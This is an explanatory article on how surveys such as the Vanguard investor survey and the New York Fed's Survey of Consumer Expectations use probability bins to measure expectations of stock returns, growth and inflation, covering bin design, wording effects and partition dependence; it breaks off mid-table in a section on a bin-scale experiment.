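# Survey questions that ask for probabilities over ranges of future returns and growth: how they are designed and what they measure

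## Why surveys ask for probabilities instead of a single forecast

Some surveys list ranges in which next year's stock return, economic growth or inflation might fall and ask respondents how likely each range is, with the answers adding up to 100%. Each range is a *bin*, and a question that asks for a probability for every bin is a *bin question* (central banks often call it a density question). The GMSU-Vanguard survey (the Vanguard survey) has asked American clients of the fund manager Vanguard bin questions about US stock returns and GDP growth every two months since February 2017. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households bin questions about inflation in its Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE). Professional economists answer similar questions in two surveys called the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), one run by the Philadelphia Fed for the US and the other by the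 European Central Bank for the euro area.

The simpler alternative is to ask for a *point forecast*, a single number in answer to "what do you expect?". For example, two investors, Anna and Ben, might both forecast a 6% stock return next year. Anna would be surprised by anything outside 5% to 7%. Ben thinks stocks will probably return more than 6%, but he also sees a real chance of a 40% crash. They should probably hold different portfolios, but a survey that asks only for a point forecast would record the same answer for both.

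### Ben's beliefs, worked through

A person's *subjective distribution* is the set of probabilities the person attaches to the possible values of an uncertain quantity. Here is Ben's, simplified to three outcomes to keep the arithmetic short.

| Return next year | Probability | Cumulative probability | Distance from the mean | Distance squared × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40% | 15% | 15% | −46 | 317.4 |
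| 12% | 40% | 55% | +6 | 14.4 |
| 16% | 45% | 100% | +10 | 45.0 |

The *mean* is the average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability: 0.15 × (−40%) + 0.40 × 12% + 0.45 × 16% = 6%. Ben does not think this return will happen. The *cumulative probability* at a given value is the chance that the outcome is at or below that value. The *median* is the value at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which for Ben is 12%. The *mode* is the most likely outcome, which for Ben is 16%.

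So Ben could answer "what do you expect?" with 6, 12 or 16, and all three answers would be correct. In *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, Charles Manski (2017) points out that surveys of professional forecasters typically ask for a prediction without specifying which of these to give. Forecasters may then give different numbers even if their beliefs are identical, or the same number when their beliefs are quite different.

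The *variance* and *standard deviation* measure spread. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, weighted by probability. Ben's is 376.8, the sum of the last column. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in percentage points, and Ben's is 19.4. If Anna puts 80% on a return of 6% and 10% each on 5% and 7%, her standard deviation is less than half a percentage point.

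About 84% of Ben's variance comes from the crash row, so a measure of his uncertainty depends heavily on how well a survey records the probability he gives to that one unlikely outcome. Researchers who use the Vanguard survey track this probability separately. They call it the *disaster probability*, the chance a respondent gives to a one-year stock return below −30%. Ben's is 15%. *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025), a review of investor surveys, reports that the average among actual Vanguard respondents generally rises after a crash.

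### What a set of bin answers pins down

People can believe in many more than three possible outcomes, but a survey can ask about only a few ranges. Suppose a question has four bins: below −30%, −30% to 0%, 0% to 20%, and above 20%. Ben assigns a 15% probability to the lowest bin and 85% to the 0% to 20% bin. Anna assigns 100% to the 0% to 20% bin.

The values that separate the bins (−30%, 0% and 20%) are the *cut points*. The cumulative probability at each cut point is the sum of the probabilities the respondent gave to all the bins below it. For Ben, these sums are 15%, 15% and 100%. At the k-th cut point, the sum is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ, where pₖ is the probability given to the k-th bin from the left.

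Anna's 100 could equally have come from someone who thinks all returns between 0% and 20% are equally likely, whose standard deviation would be 5.8 points, more than ten times hers. Ben's answers show only that his median is between 0% and 20%. The lowest and highest bins are *open-ended*, with no outer limit, so the 15 in his bottom bin would be the same whether he feared a loss of 31% or of 80%. Answers like these narrow down a person's subjective distribution but don't identify it, as Manski (2004) noted in *Measuring Expectations* about similar questions on household income. Researchers who want to know the shape of the distribution inside a bin have to assume one.

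Many surveys ask for even less. From June 2002 the University of Michigan's consumer survey asked for the percent chance that $1,000 in a diversified stock fund would be worth more than $1,000 a year later. The average of 3,257 answers was 42.0%, which implies an average 58% chance of a return of zero or less. The question measures only one point on each person's distribution, so Ben would answer 85, and so could somebody who thought the largest possible loss was 1%.

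### Uncertainty is one person's, disagreement is between people

Before bin questions became common, researchers who wanted to measure uncertainty often relied on the point forecasts they had from different people. If the forecasts were far apart, they concluded that the future looked uncertain. This method can mislead, as with Anna and Ben, who give the same forecast even though one of them is very uncertain. *Uncertainty* is the spread of one person's subjective distribution, and *disagreement* is the spread of forecasts across people.

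The quarterly survey that is now the US SPF began asking business economists for both point forecasts and bin probabilities in 1968. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) studied the 80 people who had answered at least twelve rounds up to 1981. They computed a standard deviation from each reported distribution and compared the average with the standard deviation of the same people's point forecasts.

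For inflation, the average forecaster's own uncertainty was 0.84 percentage points, and disagreement among forecasters was 0.54. For growth in GNP, measured in current dollars, uncertainty was 0.92 and disagreement was 0.76. The gap was widest near the end of the target year. With about a quarter and a half left, disagreement about inflation was only 0.34 points, while the average forecaster still reported an uncertainty of 0.76. But for GNP growth forecast more than a year before the end of the target year, disagreement exceeded uncertainty, 1.14 to 0.98.

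Disagreement also varied far more from year to year than uncertainty did. Where the two were related, a one-point rise in disagreement went with a rise of only 0.1 to 0.2 points in uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that the link might be weak because forecasters who feel unsure may keep their forecasts close to other people's to avoid an eccentric mistake. They had at most thirteen yearly observations at each forecast horizon, which is few by modern standards. They also excluded 116 replies that put all 100 points in one bin. Including those replies would have lowered average uncertainty, but not by enough to close a gap like the one for inflation.

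When everyone's subjective distributions are pooled into one, the variance of the pool equals the average of the individual variances, which measures individual uncertainty, plus the variance of the individual means, which measures disagreement. Anna and Ben have the same mean, so their pooled variance of 188.5 is all individual uncertainty, nearly all of it Ben's. If Ben is replaced with Clara, who is as sure of 16% as Anna is of 6%, the pooled variance is 25.2, of which 25 is disagreement.

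*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) tracks the first part, the average individual variance, for inflation forecasts in the euro-area SPF from 1999 to 2026. The variance was flat when forecasters expected inflation below the central bank's 2% target, and above the target it rose by 0.86 squared percentage points for each extra percentage point of expected inflation. Stock returns have no official target, so this pattern may not carry over to them. Vanguard respondents' views on returns differ from one another much more than their average view moves over time, and Giglio and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to people who stay optimistic or pessimistic from one survey to the next.

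Confusing uncertainty with disagreement can mislead even readers of official forecasts. In 2017 Manski compared the Bank of England's fan charts with the projections that the US Federal Reserve publishes. A fan chart shows the uncertainty of the committee as a whole but not the disagreement among its members. The Fed publishes the range of point forecasts, one from each policymaker, which doesn't show how uncertain each of them is. If both showed inflation between 1% and 3%, the fan chart would mean that the committee ruled out anything outside that range, while the Fed's projections would mean only that every policymaker's best guess fell within it.

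### How economists came to ask

Psychologists and sociologists had long asked people about their expectations, but for decades economists mostly refused to. *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994) traces this refusal to a dispute over a household survey that the Federal Reserve began funding in the 1940s. The survey asked questions such as whether people expected to be making more or less money in a year. In 1955 a Fed-appointed committee doubted that the answers could predict what individual households would do, and in 1964 a large study by the economist Thomas Juster found that they had little predictive value. By the mid-1960s mainstream opinion had turned against expectations data of every kind, and economics students were taught to rely on what people do and ignore what they say.

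Dominitz and Manski accept the criticism of the old questions but think economists drew far too broad a lesson from it. The questions that failed were vague and had verbal answers. One person's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely", and three or four phrases give respondents little room to say how unsure they are. A percentage at least means the same thing to everyone who understands it.

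Juster had already proposed the remedy in 1966. He reasoned that people who say they intend to buy a car mean that the probability is high enough to make "yes" a better answer than "no", so a survey might as well ask for the probability. His scale had eleven steps, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", and the answers predicted later purchases better than the yes-or-no question did. Market researchers adopted the idea, but economists made little use of it for about 25 years. The forecasters' survey of 1968 was a rare exception.

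Household surveys began asking for probabilities around 1990. The Bank of Italy's survey for 1989 let researchers measure how uncertain people were about their own earnings, which a single forecast could not have shown. Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese used it in *Earnings Uncertainty and Precautionary Saving* to test whether households with more uncertain earnings save more. The results were consistent with this, although uncertainty explained only a small part of saving. The US Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, started asking percent-chance questions in 1992, and the SCE followed in 2013.

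Dominitz and Manski started the Survey of Economic Expectations in 1993 as part of a national telephone poll. They asked each person for the lowest and highest household income that seemed possible over the next year, and then for the percent chance that income would be below each of four thresholds in that region. Of 622 people, 437 (70%) gave a full set of usable answers. Only 63% of the same sample would say what their household had earned in the past year.

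The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's four answers and used it to estimate a median and an *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the distribution. Economists who studied saving had usually assumed that this width was the same for everyone or grew in proportion to income. The survey contradicted both assumptions. Among the 95 people whose median was between $40,000 and $60,000, 20 had an interquartile range of $25,000 or more and another 20 had one below $5,000. Thirteen of these last 20 had a range of exactly zero, partly because the method fits a single point when at least three of the four answers are 0 or 100. Even without those 13 people the differences are large, and a survey of point forecasts would not have measured them.

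When Manski began asking survey respondents for probabilities, other researchers told him that people would refuse to answer or would only say 0, 50 or 100. In 2004 he reported that respondents were as willing to answer percent-chance questions as verbal ones on the same subjects, and that they used the whole scale, typically rounding to the nearest 5. In the 2006 round of the Health and Retirement Study, only a small fraction of respondents answered every percent-chance question with 0, 50 or 100.

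Those findings come from questions about one event at a time, and bin questions are harder to answer. Trials before the SCE suggest that people can handle them too, at least for inflation. Manski reports that in one trial, 96% of respondents gave some probability to more than one bin, and respondents used between four and five bins on average. In another, the figures were 89% and nearly four bins.

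People were willing to answer these questions, but some of their early answers were inaccurate. In 1994, men in the Survey of Economic Expectations put their chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16% on average, although only 5% of them had been burgled in the previous year. Teenagers in another survey greatly overestimated their risk of dying. Manski considers these cases exceptions and thinks people generally give sensible, consistent answers about well-defined events that matter in their own lives. Next year's stock return is well defined, but it presumably matters more to respondents who own stocks.

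Manski's larger argument for asking people for probabilities is that behaviour alone cannot separate what they believe from what they want. His illustration is a laboratory game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign of fairness. Manski worked out what six imaginary types of proposer would do, combining two kinds of preference, selfish and fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are purely selfish.

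Economists usually got around the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that everyone knows the true odds. The answers to the stock-fund question make that hard to believe. Hardly anyone has private information about the whole market, so under rational expectations the answers should have been similar, but their standard deviation was 28.6 percentage points. An investor who keeps most of her savings in cash may dislike risk, or she may think, as Ben does, that a crash is fairly likely, and her account statements would look the same either way.

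## How a bin question is put together

### The Vanguard question, screen by screen

*Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the screens from one complete run of a survey of Vanguard clients. A welcome page tells them that they don't need to know much about a topic and should just make their best prediction. They then answer three blocks of questions, on stock returns, GDP growth and bond returns. The software randomly chooses whether the stock block or the GDP block comes first, and the bond block always comes last.

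The stock block opens by asking for two point forecasts, the return over the next 12 months and the average annual return over the next 10 years. A note under each question defines the return as the percentage change in value that the respondent expects from holding every stock on the US market, counting both dividends and price changes. Respondents type a number with at most one decimal place.

Respondents then reach the bin question, which offers five "scenarios" for the return over the next 12 months: above 40%, 30% to 40%, −10% to 30%, −30% to −10%, and below −30%. Some respondents see the highest bin at the top and others see the lowest, again at random. Each bin has an empty box for a percentage. Below the boxes, the page shows the total so far and the probability still to fill in, and a bar chart on the right changes with every entry. The software accepts only answers that add up to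 100%. Giglio and colleagues print a completed example with answers of 2.5%, 20%, 55%, 15% and 7.5%, starting from the highest bin.

Ben, who fears a 40% crash but otherwise expects 12% or 16%, would type 15 for the lowest bin and 85 for the middle one. Anna, who is sure of about 6%, and Clara, who is equally sure of 16%, would both type 100 for the middle bin, which is 40 percentage points wide. Only the point forecasts they gave earlier in the survey show that their expectations are ten points apart.

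At the end of the block, respondents rate on five-point scales how difficult they found the questions and how confident they are in their answers. The GDP block follows the same pattern, with point forecasts for average annual growth over the next three and the next ten years, then five bins for the three-year average: above 9% a year, 3% to 9%, 0% to 3%, −3% to 0%, and below −3%. The bond block has no bins, and respondents instead give the return they would expect if they bought a 10-year Treasury bond that pays everything at maturity and sold it after a year.

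### Why the cut points are where they are

The outer cut points have to be far enough out to catch only extreme events, but not so far that nearly everyone answers zero and the question measures little. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) say in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* that they used the historical record to choose tails that were extreme but still had a substantial probability. The table compares that record with the answers from the first 21 waves (rounds) of their survey, from February 2017 to June 2020.

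| One-year stock return | Share of history, 1927–2014 | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −30% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3% |
| −30% to −10% | 11.6% | 14.5% | 10% |
| −10% to 30% | 65.9% | 70.1% | 75% |
| 30% to 40% | 13.8% | 7.3% | 5% |
| Above 40% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

On average, respondents thought a loss of more than 10% was somewhat more likely than it was in the historical record (19.8% against 15.3%), and a gain of more than 30% much less likely (10% against 18.8%).

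The historical shares are a rough guide, especially in the tails, because 3.7% of 88 years is only a little over three years. An investor who thinks the true chance of a crash is 2% or 6% contradicts little evidence.

The average disaster probability of 5.3% also describes few people. At least a quarter of responses put it at zero, the median was 3%, and a tenth were at 10% or higher. A minority of high answers pulls the average up. At least about a tenth of responses put all 100 points in the middle bin, as Anna and Clara would.

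The GDP bins fit the answers less well.

| Annual GDP growth over three years | Share of history, 1929–2015 | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −3% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 2% |
| −3% to 0% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 10% |
| 0% to 3% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 60% |
| 3% to 9% | 50.8% | 20.0% | 10% |
| Above 9% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

Growth was between 3% and 9% for half of the historical period, but respondents gave that bin only a 20% chance. They could still be right, because the record includes the Second World War and the fast decades after it, and American growth has been slower since. The cut point at 3% is awkward because the median and 75th percentile of the point forecasts for three-year growth were both exactly 3%, so many people's best guess was on the border between two bins. They had to split their probability between a bin three points wide and one six points wide, and the wording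 doesn't make clear which bin includes 3%.

The disaster bin for GDP is based on even less history than the one for stocks. There are only about 29 separate three-year periods between 1929 and 2015, so a frequency of 4.2% amounts to roughly one period.

### Who answers

Vanguard recruits respondents by email. In February 2017 it invited 40,000 clients, 80% with ordinary retail accounts and 20% in employers' retirement plans. All were over 21, had at least $10,000 at Vanguard and received their statements by email. Vanguard told them that the survey would take less than ten minutes, was "not a test of your knowledge" and would not ask for personal financial information. It invited 14,500 new people in each wave from the sixth on.

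Between 2.5% and 4% of people complete the survey when Vanguard first contacts them. Those who don't reply get two more invitations, to which 1% to 2% respond, and Vanguard then stops inviting the rest. Anyone who has answered once keeps receiving invitations, and 10% to 15% of this group answer in a typical wave. The survey collected 46,419 responses in 21 waves, an average of more than 2,000 per wave. Over 40% of the responses came from people who had answered at least four times, so researchers can follow the same person's beliefs for years.

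A 3% response rate would be a serious problem for a survey meant to describe the whole population. Armantier, Topa and colleagues (2017) report in *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* that 54% of the people invited to the New York Fed's household survey in 2014 completed their first survey. But those people had already answered a different survey by mail and said they were interested in joining a paid panel. The New York Fed also paid them $15 for each survey, while Vanguard pays nothing.

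The people who answer the Vanguard survey are not typical even of Vanguard's clients. Their average age is 60, compared with 52 for those who don't reply, and 69% are men, compared with 54%. They have an average of $520,000 at Vanguard, about twice as much as the others, and they log in twice as often. Giglio and colleagues see this as an advantage because the beliefs of wealthy investors who trade are the most likely to move prices. That is reasonable for research on asset prices, but it doesn't justify treating the average disaster probability as what Americans in general believe.

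Most respondents didn't find the questions very hard. On a scale where 2 means "not very difficult" and 3 "somewhat difficult", the stock block averaged 2.35, the GDP block 2.46 and the bond block 2.84. Average confidence was close to "somewhat confident" for stocks and GDP and lower for bonds. Each rating covers a whole block, so we can't tell whether the bins were harder than the point forecasts. Potter, Del Negro and colleagues (2017) report in *The Advantages of Probabilistic Survey Questions* that, in tests of inflation questions before the SCE began, people rated the bin questions only slightly harder than the corresponding point forecasts and almost never skipped them.

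Respondents spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the Vanguard survey, which Giglio and colleagues take as a sign that they were not clicking through carelessly. But the fastest tenth finished in under four minutes. The survey asks for at least 21 answers, so this group averaged about 11 seconds or less per answer, including reading time.

### The answers from 2017 to 2025

Some respondents typed implausible point forecasts, such as a one-year return of 400% or −100%, so Giglio and colleagues discard the top and bottom 1% of answers to each open question. After this trimming, the average forecast for the one-year stock return in the first 21 waves was 4.64%, and the middle 80% of forecasts ran from −1% to 10%. The average forecast for the ten-year return was 6.64% a year. Bin probabilities don't need trimming because they can't go below 0 or above 100.

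The team had prepared from the start to send an extra wave at short notice if the market crashed. A regular wave went out on 11 February 2020, almost exactly at the market's peak, and the extra one followed on the evening of 11 March, when the S&P 500 was down 19.2%. Between the two waves, the average expected one-year return fell from about 6% to between 1% and 2%. The average disaster probability rose from 4.5% to 8% for stocks and from 5% to 8.5% for GDP.

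The lowest stock bin described a slightly different event in each month because its cut point is 30% below the market's level on the day of the answer. In February, that was 30% below the peak. By March the index had already lost 19%, so a further 30% fall would have left it about 43% below the peak. Respondents thought this deeper fall was more likely than they had thought the 30% fall was in February.

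The largest shift in the updated series, which runs from February 2017 to August 2025, came in April 2025. The US government announced wide-ranging tariffs on 2 April, and a regular survey wave went out six days later. Giglio and colleagues report in their 2025 review that the average expected one-year return fell below zero for the first time in the survey's history. The disaster probability rose from 6% to 12% for stocks and from 8% to 13.8% for GDP, and expected three-year growth fell from 2.5% to about 1.6% a year. Ten-year forecasts moved less, with expected stock returns falling and expected GDP growth rising slightly, as it had in 2020.

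The online appendix to *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* compares the Vanguard averages with four other surveys, which gives some reassurance that they are not peculiar to Vanguard. Before the pandemic, the average expected return was similar in level and movement to the one in Duke University's survey of chief financial officers, who answer a directly comparable question. The surveys diverged in spring 2020, when optimism fell among Vanguard clients and members of the American Association of Individual Investors, but the share of investors expecting a rise went up in a survey run by the economist Robert Shiller. Giglio and colleagues leave the reason open. The surveys differ in both their questions and their respondents, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

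### Other ways to ask

The 2024 questionnaire for the New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations* (SCE) asks about inflation in the same order as the Vanguard survey, point forecast first and bins second, but with twice as many bins. Respondents first choose between "inflation" and "deflation" and then give a best guess for the rate. The bins for inflation are 0% to 2%, 2% to 4%, 4% to 8%, 8% to 12%, and 12% or higher. Five matching bins cover deflation, so respondents don't have to deal with minus signs. Respondents see a running total as they type, and if their final total isn't 100, they see a message with the total and a request to change their answers.

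These bins are narrowest near zero, where inflation usually is, whereas the Vanguard bins for returns are widest in the middle. An SCE respondent can therefore show that she expects 1% rather than 3%, but a Vanguard respondent can't use the bins to separate 6% from 16%. The New York Fed needed detail in the centre because it wanted to know whether households' expectations were close to its inflation target, while the Vanguard researchers cared most about crashes.

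The SCE also has an introduction to the probability scale, which explains that 0 means no chance and 100 means certainty and gives examples, such as 18 percent for "not much chance". The Vanguard screens have no such introduction. For the stock market, however, the SCE asks only for the percent chance that stock prices will be higher in 12 months.

Armantier and colleagues explain that the SCE's bin questions are similar in format to those in the American SPF and the Bank of Italy's household survey. The American SPF uses bins for inflation and output. The European SPF asks every quarter for point forecasts and probabilities for inflation, unemployment and GDP growth. Neither has bins for stock returns. The American bins refer to a calendar year, so a forecaster has much less left to be unsure about in November than in February. The Vanguard question always covers the 12 months from the day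 of the answer, so its results are easier to compare across waves.

Other surveys ask for the chance that an outcome will pass each of several thresholds, instead of using bins. Dominitz and Manski's income questions worked this way, with thresholds chosen to suit each person. The RAND American Life Panel, an online panel of US adults, has asked for the chance that the stock market will go up, that it will gain more than 20% and that it will lose more than 20%. The Health and Retirement Study usually asks for the chance of any gain and of a gain of 20% or more, and in some years it has used other thresholds between −40% and +40%.

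Threshold answers contain the same kind of information as bin answers and can be converted into them by subtraction. Ben would give the RAND panel an 85% chance of a rise, a 0% chance of gaining more than 20%, and a 15% chance of losing more than 20%. His implied bins are 15% below −20%, 0% between −20% and 0%, 85% between 0% and 20%, and 0% above 20%.

Subtracting the answer to one threshold question from the answer to another can produce a negative probability. If someone reports a 40% chance of a rise and then a 45% chance of a rise of more than 20%, the implied probability of a gain between 0% and 20% is −5%. Potter and colleagues give this problem as a reason why the New York Fed chose bins. With bins, answers of zero or more are inconsistent only if they don't add up to 100. They report that a short instruction and a running total made this mistake negligibly rare.

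A running total needs a screen, but interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study mostly work by telephone. Respondents would find it much harder to remember five ranges and keep a sum in their heads than to answer one question at a time.

### Simpler words for the stock market

The Health and Retirement Study's stock question is short but hard to read. It describes a mutual fund that owns "blue chip" shares, such as the companies in the Dow Jones index, and asks how likely the fund is to gain value over the next year. Its reading level is grade 13.5, beyond the end of high school, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. In 2006, 24% of respondents did not answer it, while 4% did not answer a question about their chance of living to 75, which has a grade 3.3 reading level.

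People may find death easier to think about than the Dow. To separate the effect of wording from that of topic, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Eliciting Stock Market Expectations*, randomly assigned people to the original question or to a plainer one with a reading level of 4.5, which asked how likely "the stock market" was to have risen a year later. The study used an internet panel of 1,516 people, most of them over 50. Of those given the original question, 10.5% skipped it, compared with 4.3% for the plain version. People also rated the plain version as slightly clearer and easier. The average answer was almost the same, at 47.9% for the plain version and 48.5% for the original. But only 40.3% of those who answered the plain version felt sure about their number, compared with 45.8% for the original. The plain question may have seemed vaguer, or it may have drawn answers from unsure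 people who would have skipped the original.

The second experiment used 2,831 members of the RAND panel and asked about a gain of 5% within a month. The plain wording again reduced skipping, from 1.2% to 0.4%. This time it also raised the average reported chance, from 25.1% to 29.1%. The market had gained more than 5% in only 14.3% of the one-month periods in the previous year, so Chin and Bruine de Bruin concluded that the plain wording gave less valid answers.

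That conclusion is less certain than the result on skipping, partly because the benchmark covers only one year of overlapping months. The questions also differed in more than difficulty. The original asked about a gain of "more than 5%", while the plain one asked about a market that would be "5% higher", which some people may have understood as "about 5%" or "at least 5%". The experiments do show that a technical phrase can put people off answering and that an everyday phrase can leave them unsure what they are being asked. As a compromise, the Vanguard survey uses a short question with a definition beneath it.

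### What the wording has to settle

A small difference in how a term is defined can move an answer into a different bin. The Vanguard note on stock returns doesn't mention inflation, so most people presumably give a *nominal* return, which isn't adjusted for rising prices. Suppose an investor expects stocks to lose 8% while consumer prices rise 4%. Her nominal loss falls in the middle bin, but her *real* loss, after inflation, is 11.5%, which falls in the next bin down. The GDP question does specify real growth, but its note describes real GDP as the total real value of what the country produces, which doesn't explain "real" to people who don't know the term.

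Dividends cause a similar problem near zero. If share prices fall 1% and companies pay dividends worth 2%, the total return is positive. An investor who expects this should give a positive number in the Vanguard survey and a low probability in the SCE, which asks only about prices. The Vanguard bond question avoids this because it is about a bond that pays nothing before maturity, so the bond's return over the year is just its change in price.

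People also need to know which prices or stocks the question is about. In New York Fed tests, people asked about "prices in general" or "prices you pay" thought more about their own shopping, such as food and gasoline, than people asked about the "rate of inflation". People who think about particular prices tend to report more extreme expectations, so the SCE uses the word "inflation". The Vanguard definition, with its portfolio of every American stock, should similarly discourage people from answering about the funds they own, though nobody seems to have tested this.

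Questions that cover several years need to specify whether growth means an annual average or a total. An economy that grows 2% a year for three years grows 6.1% in total. Someone who expects this should give the most probability to the 0% to 3% bin in the Vanguard survey, but will favour the 3% to 9% bin if she thinks of the total. At the bottom of the scale, growth of −3% a year means a fall of 8.7% over the three years, a much deeper slump than "−3%" may suggest.

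Respondents sometimes misread questions about yearly change over several years. The University of Michigan's survey asks by what percent a year prices will change over the next 5 to 10 years. In the New York Fed's tests, some people thought of five years and others of ten, and some gave the total change instead of the yearly one. Michigan's interviewers ask a follow-up question to check for totals only when the answer is above 5%, so they miss anyone who means a total of 4%. When the New York Fed asked everyone the follow-up question, the median expectation was 3.7%. It would have been 4.3% under the Michigan rule. The Vanguard survey prints "per year" beside each GDP bin but has no follow-up question to catch people who overlook it.

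## How the choice of bins changes the answers

Even people who understand every word of a bin question may answer differently if the bins change. One of the two main explanations is that respondents assume whoever wrote the question put normal values in the middle and unusual ones at the ends, so they place their own answers near the middle too. In 1985, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and three co-authors found that people who had to pick one range from a list gave different answers when the list covered different values. Many later studies have found the same.

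In the second explanation, respondents begin by giving every bin an equal share, then move probability towards the bins they find more likely, but not far enough. This can happen even if they take no hint from the bins. Psychologists call it *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the possible outcomes are divided, or partitioned. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen set out this account in 2005. If the first explanation is right, sliding the whole list of bins up or down should move the answers, and if the second is right, cutting one range into more bins should raise the total probability people give it.

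### What someone with no view seems to believe

Suppose Dan has no idea what stocks will do next year and types 20 into each of the five Vanguard boxes. To calculate a mean, a researcher has to choose one value for each bin. The table uses the midpoints of the three closed bins, and −40% and 50% for the two open-ended ones.

| Bin | Dan's answer | Value used | Distance from the mean | Distance squared × probability |
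|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −30% | 20% | −40% | −47 | 441.8 |
| −30% to −10% | 20% | −20% | −27 | 145.8 |
| −10% to 30% | 20% | 10% | +3 | 1.8 |
| 30% to 40% | 20% | 35% | +28 | 156.8 |
| Above 40% | 20% | 50% | +43 | 369.8 |

Dan's *implied mean*, the average outcome computed from his bin answers, is 7%, which looks sensible next to the 6.64% a year that the average Vanguard respondent forecast over ten years. His *implied standard deviation*, computed from the last column, is about 33 points. Dan knows nothing about future returns, so both numbers come entirely from the cut points and the values chosen for the end bins. If every value in the third column were ten points higher, his five answers of 20% would imply a mean of 17%. If every value were twice as large, the standard deviation would be 67 points.

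The GDP question has the same property. A respondent who assigns 20% to each of the five bins implies expected growth of 2.7% a year, if each open-ended bin is assumed to be as wide as its neighbour. That is close to the median Vanguard respondent's own forecast of 3%.

The bin from 30% to 40% is ten points wide and the middle bin is forty, so Dan's answers also imply, implausibly, that a return between 30% and 31% is four times as likely as one between 5% and 6%.

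Real Vanguard respondents are not like Dan. At least half of the responses gave the top bin nothing and at least a quarter gave the bottom bin nothing, and nobody who starts from 20 and stops partway ends at zero. A weaker pull is harder to rule out. Suppose that each answer is a blend,

answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief,

where w is the weight on the equal share. The average answer for the top bin was 2.7%, so the average w can't be above 13.5%. But w doesn't have to be large to matter for a rare event. With a weight of 10%, people who believed that a crash had a 3.7% chance, its historical frequency, would report 5.3%, which is exactly the average disaster probability in the first 21 waves. The Vanguard data can't tell us whether respondents are somewhat pessimistic or are leaning slightly on the scale, because everyone saw the same cut points.

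### Thirteen scales for one question

The best evidence comes from an experiment on inflation. In December 2021, when US inflation was 7.2%, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023, *Measuring Inflation Expectations*) gave 1,301 Americans the SCE's bin question with one of thirteen scales, chosen at random. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and race, and about 100 people saw each scale. They excluded 22 people from the analysis, nearly all because their answers didn't add up to 100.

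Becker and colleagues reversed the SCE's order by putting the bins before the point forecast, so that people's forecasts couldn't influence their bin answers. They then asked whether people expected inflation or deflation, and at what rate.

One group saw the SCE's ten bins. Four other groups saw these bins with every cut point shifted up or down by the same amount. The means and standard deviations below use bin midpoints.

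| Scale | Closed bins cover | Implied mean | Implied standard deviation | Probability given to deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points lower | −24% to 0% | −0.53% | 3.36 | 35.7% |
| 4 points lower | −16% to 8% | 4.64% | 4.10 | 18.4% |
| SCE | −12% to 12% | 5.87% | 3.81 | 9.3% |
| 4 points higher | −8% to 16% | 6.83% | 4.15 | 5.9% |
| 12 points higher | 0% to 24% | 8.34% | 4.07 | 3.0% |

The last column is the most trustworthy because all five scales have a cut point at zero. It therefore compares answers about the same event, with no assumption about where in a bin the probability lies. The lowest scale almost quadrupled the probability respondents gave to deflation, and the highest cut it by two-thirds. Only the four-point upward shift had an effect small enough to be due to chance.

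The means are harder to interpret, particularly the −0.53% on the lowest scale, which has one bin for all positive rates, "0% or higher". Becker and colleagues treat an open-ended bin as twice as wide as its neighbour, so they would record somebody who was certain of 7% inflation as expecting 4%. Some of the drop in the mean is therefore an artefact of that assumption. On the other three shifted scales, where people put little probability in the open-ended bins, the mean moved by between a fifth and a third of the distance the scale moved, whereas Dan's would have moved the full distance.

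For another four groups, the researchers multiplied every cut point by the same number, which stretched or shrank the scale around zero. The last column gives the standard deviation across people of the implied means.

| Scale | Closed bins cover | Implied mean | Implied standard deviation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as wide | −3% to 3% | 2.66% | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Half as wide | −6% to 6% | 4.81% | 2.16 | 2.03 |
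| SCE | −12% to 12% | 5.87% | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Twice as wide | −24% to 24% | 6.76% | 7.61 | 6.54 |
| Four times as wide | −48% to 48% | 11.77% | 11.09 | 12.39 |

Doubling the width of the bins doubled people's measured uncertainty. This seems to be because respondents used about six bins on average whichever of these scales they saw. Someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three bins on the SCE scale, two on the scale twice as wide and one on the widest. If people were reporting a distribution they already had in mind, they would use fewer bins as the bins got wider. They mostly didn't, so their answers spread out as the bins widened.

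The narrowest scale has the same defect as the lowest one. Most people who expected inflation to stay near 7% had to use its top bin, "3% or higher", which the researchers count as 4%. But narrowing the scale also changed the answers for ranges that don't include open-ended bins. People gave a 13% chance to inflation between −2% and 2% on the SCE scale and 26% on the narrowest one. The probability they gave to inflation between −8% and 8% fell from 68.5% on the SCE scale to 52.7% on the widest. Halving the scale did not significantly change the probability of inflation between −4% and 4%.

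The last four groups provide the direct test of partition dependence. Their scales still ran from −12% to 12% but had more or fewer bins near the centre. For three of the four scales, the table compares the probability people gave to a range with the probability it would get if they split their answers equally across the bins.

| Bins on the altered scale | Range compared | Equal split: SCE → altered scale | Actual answers: SCE → altered scale |
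|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2% to 2% | 20% → 33% | 13.0% → 17.3% |
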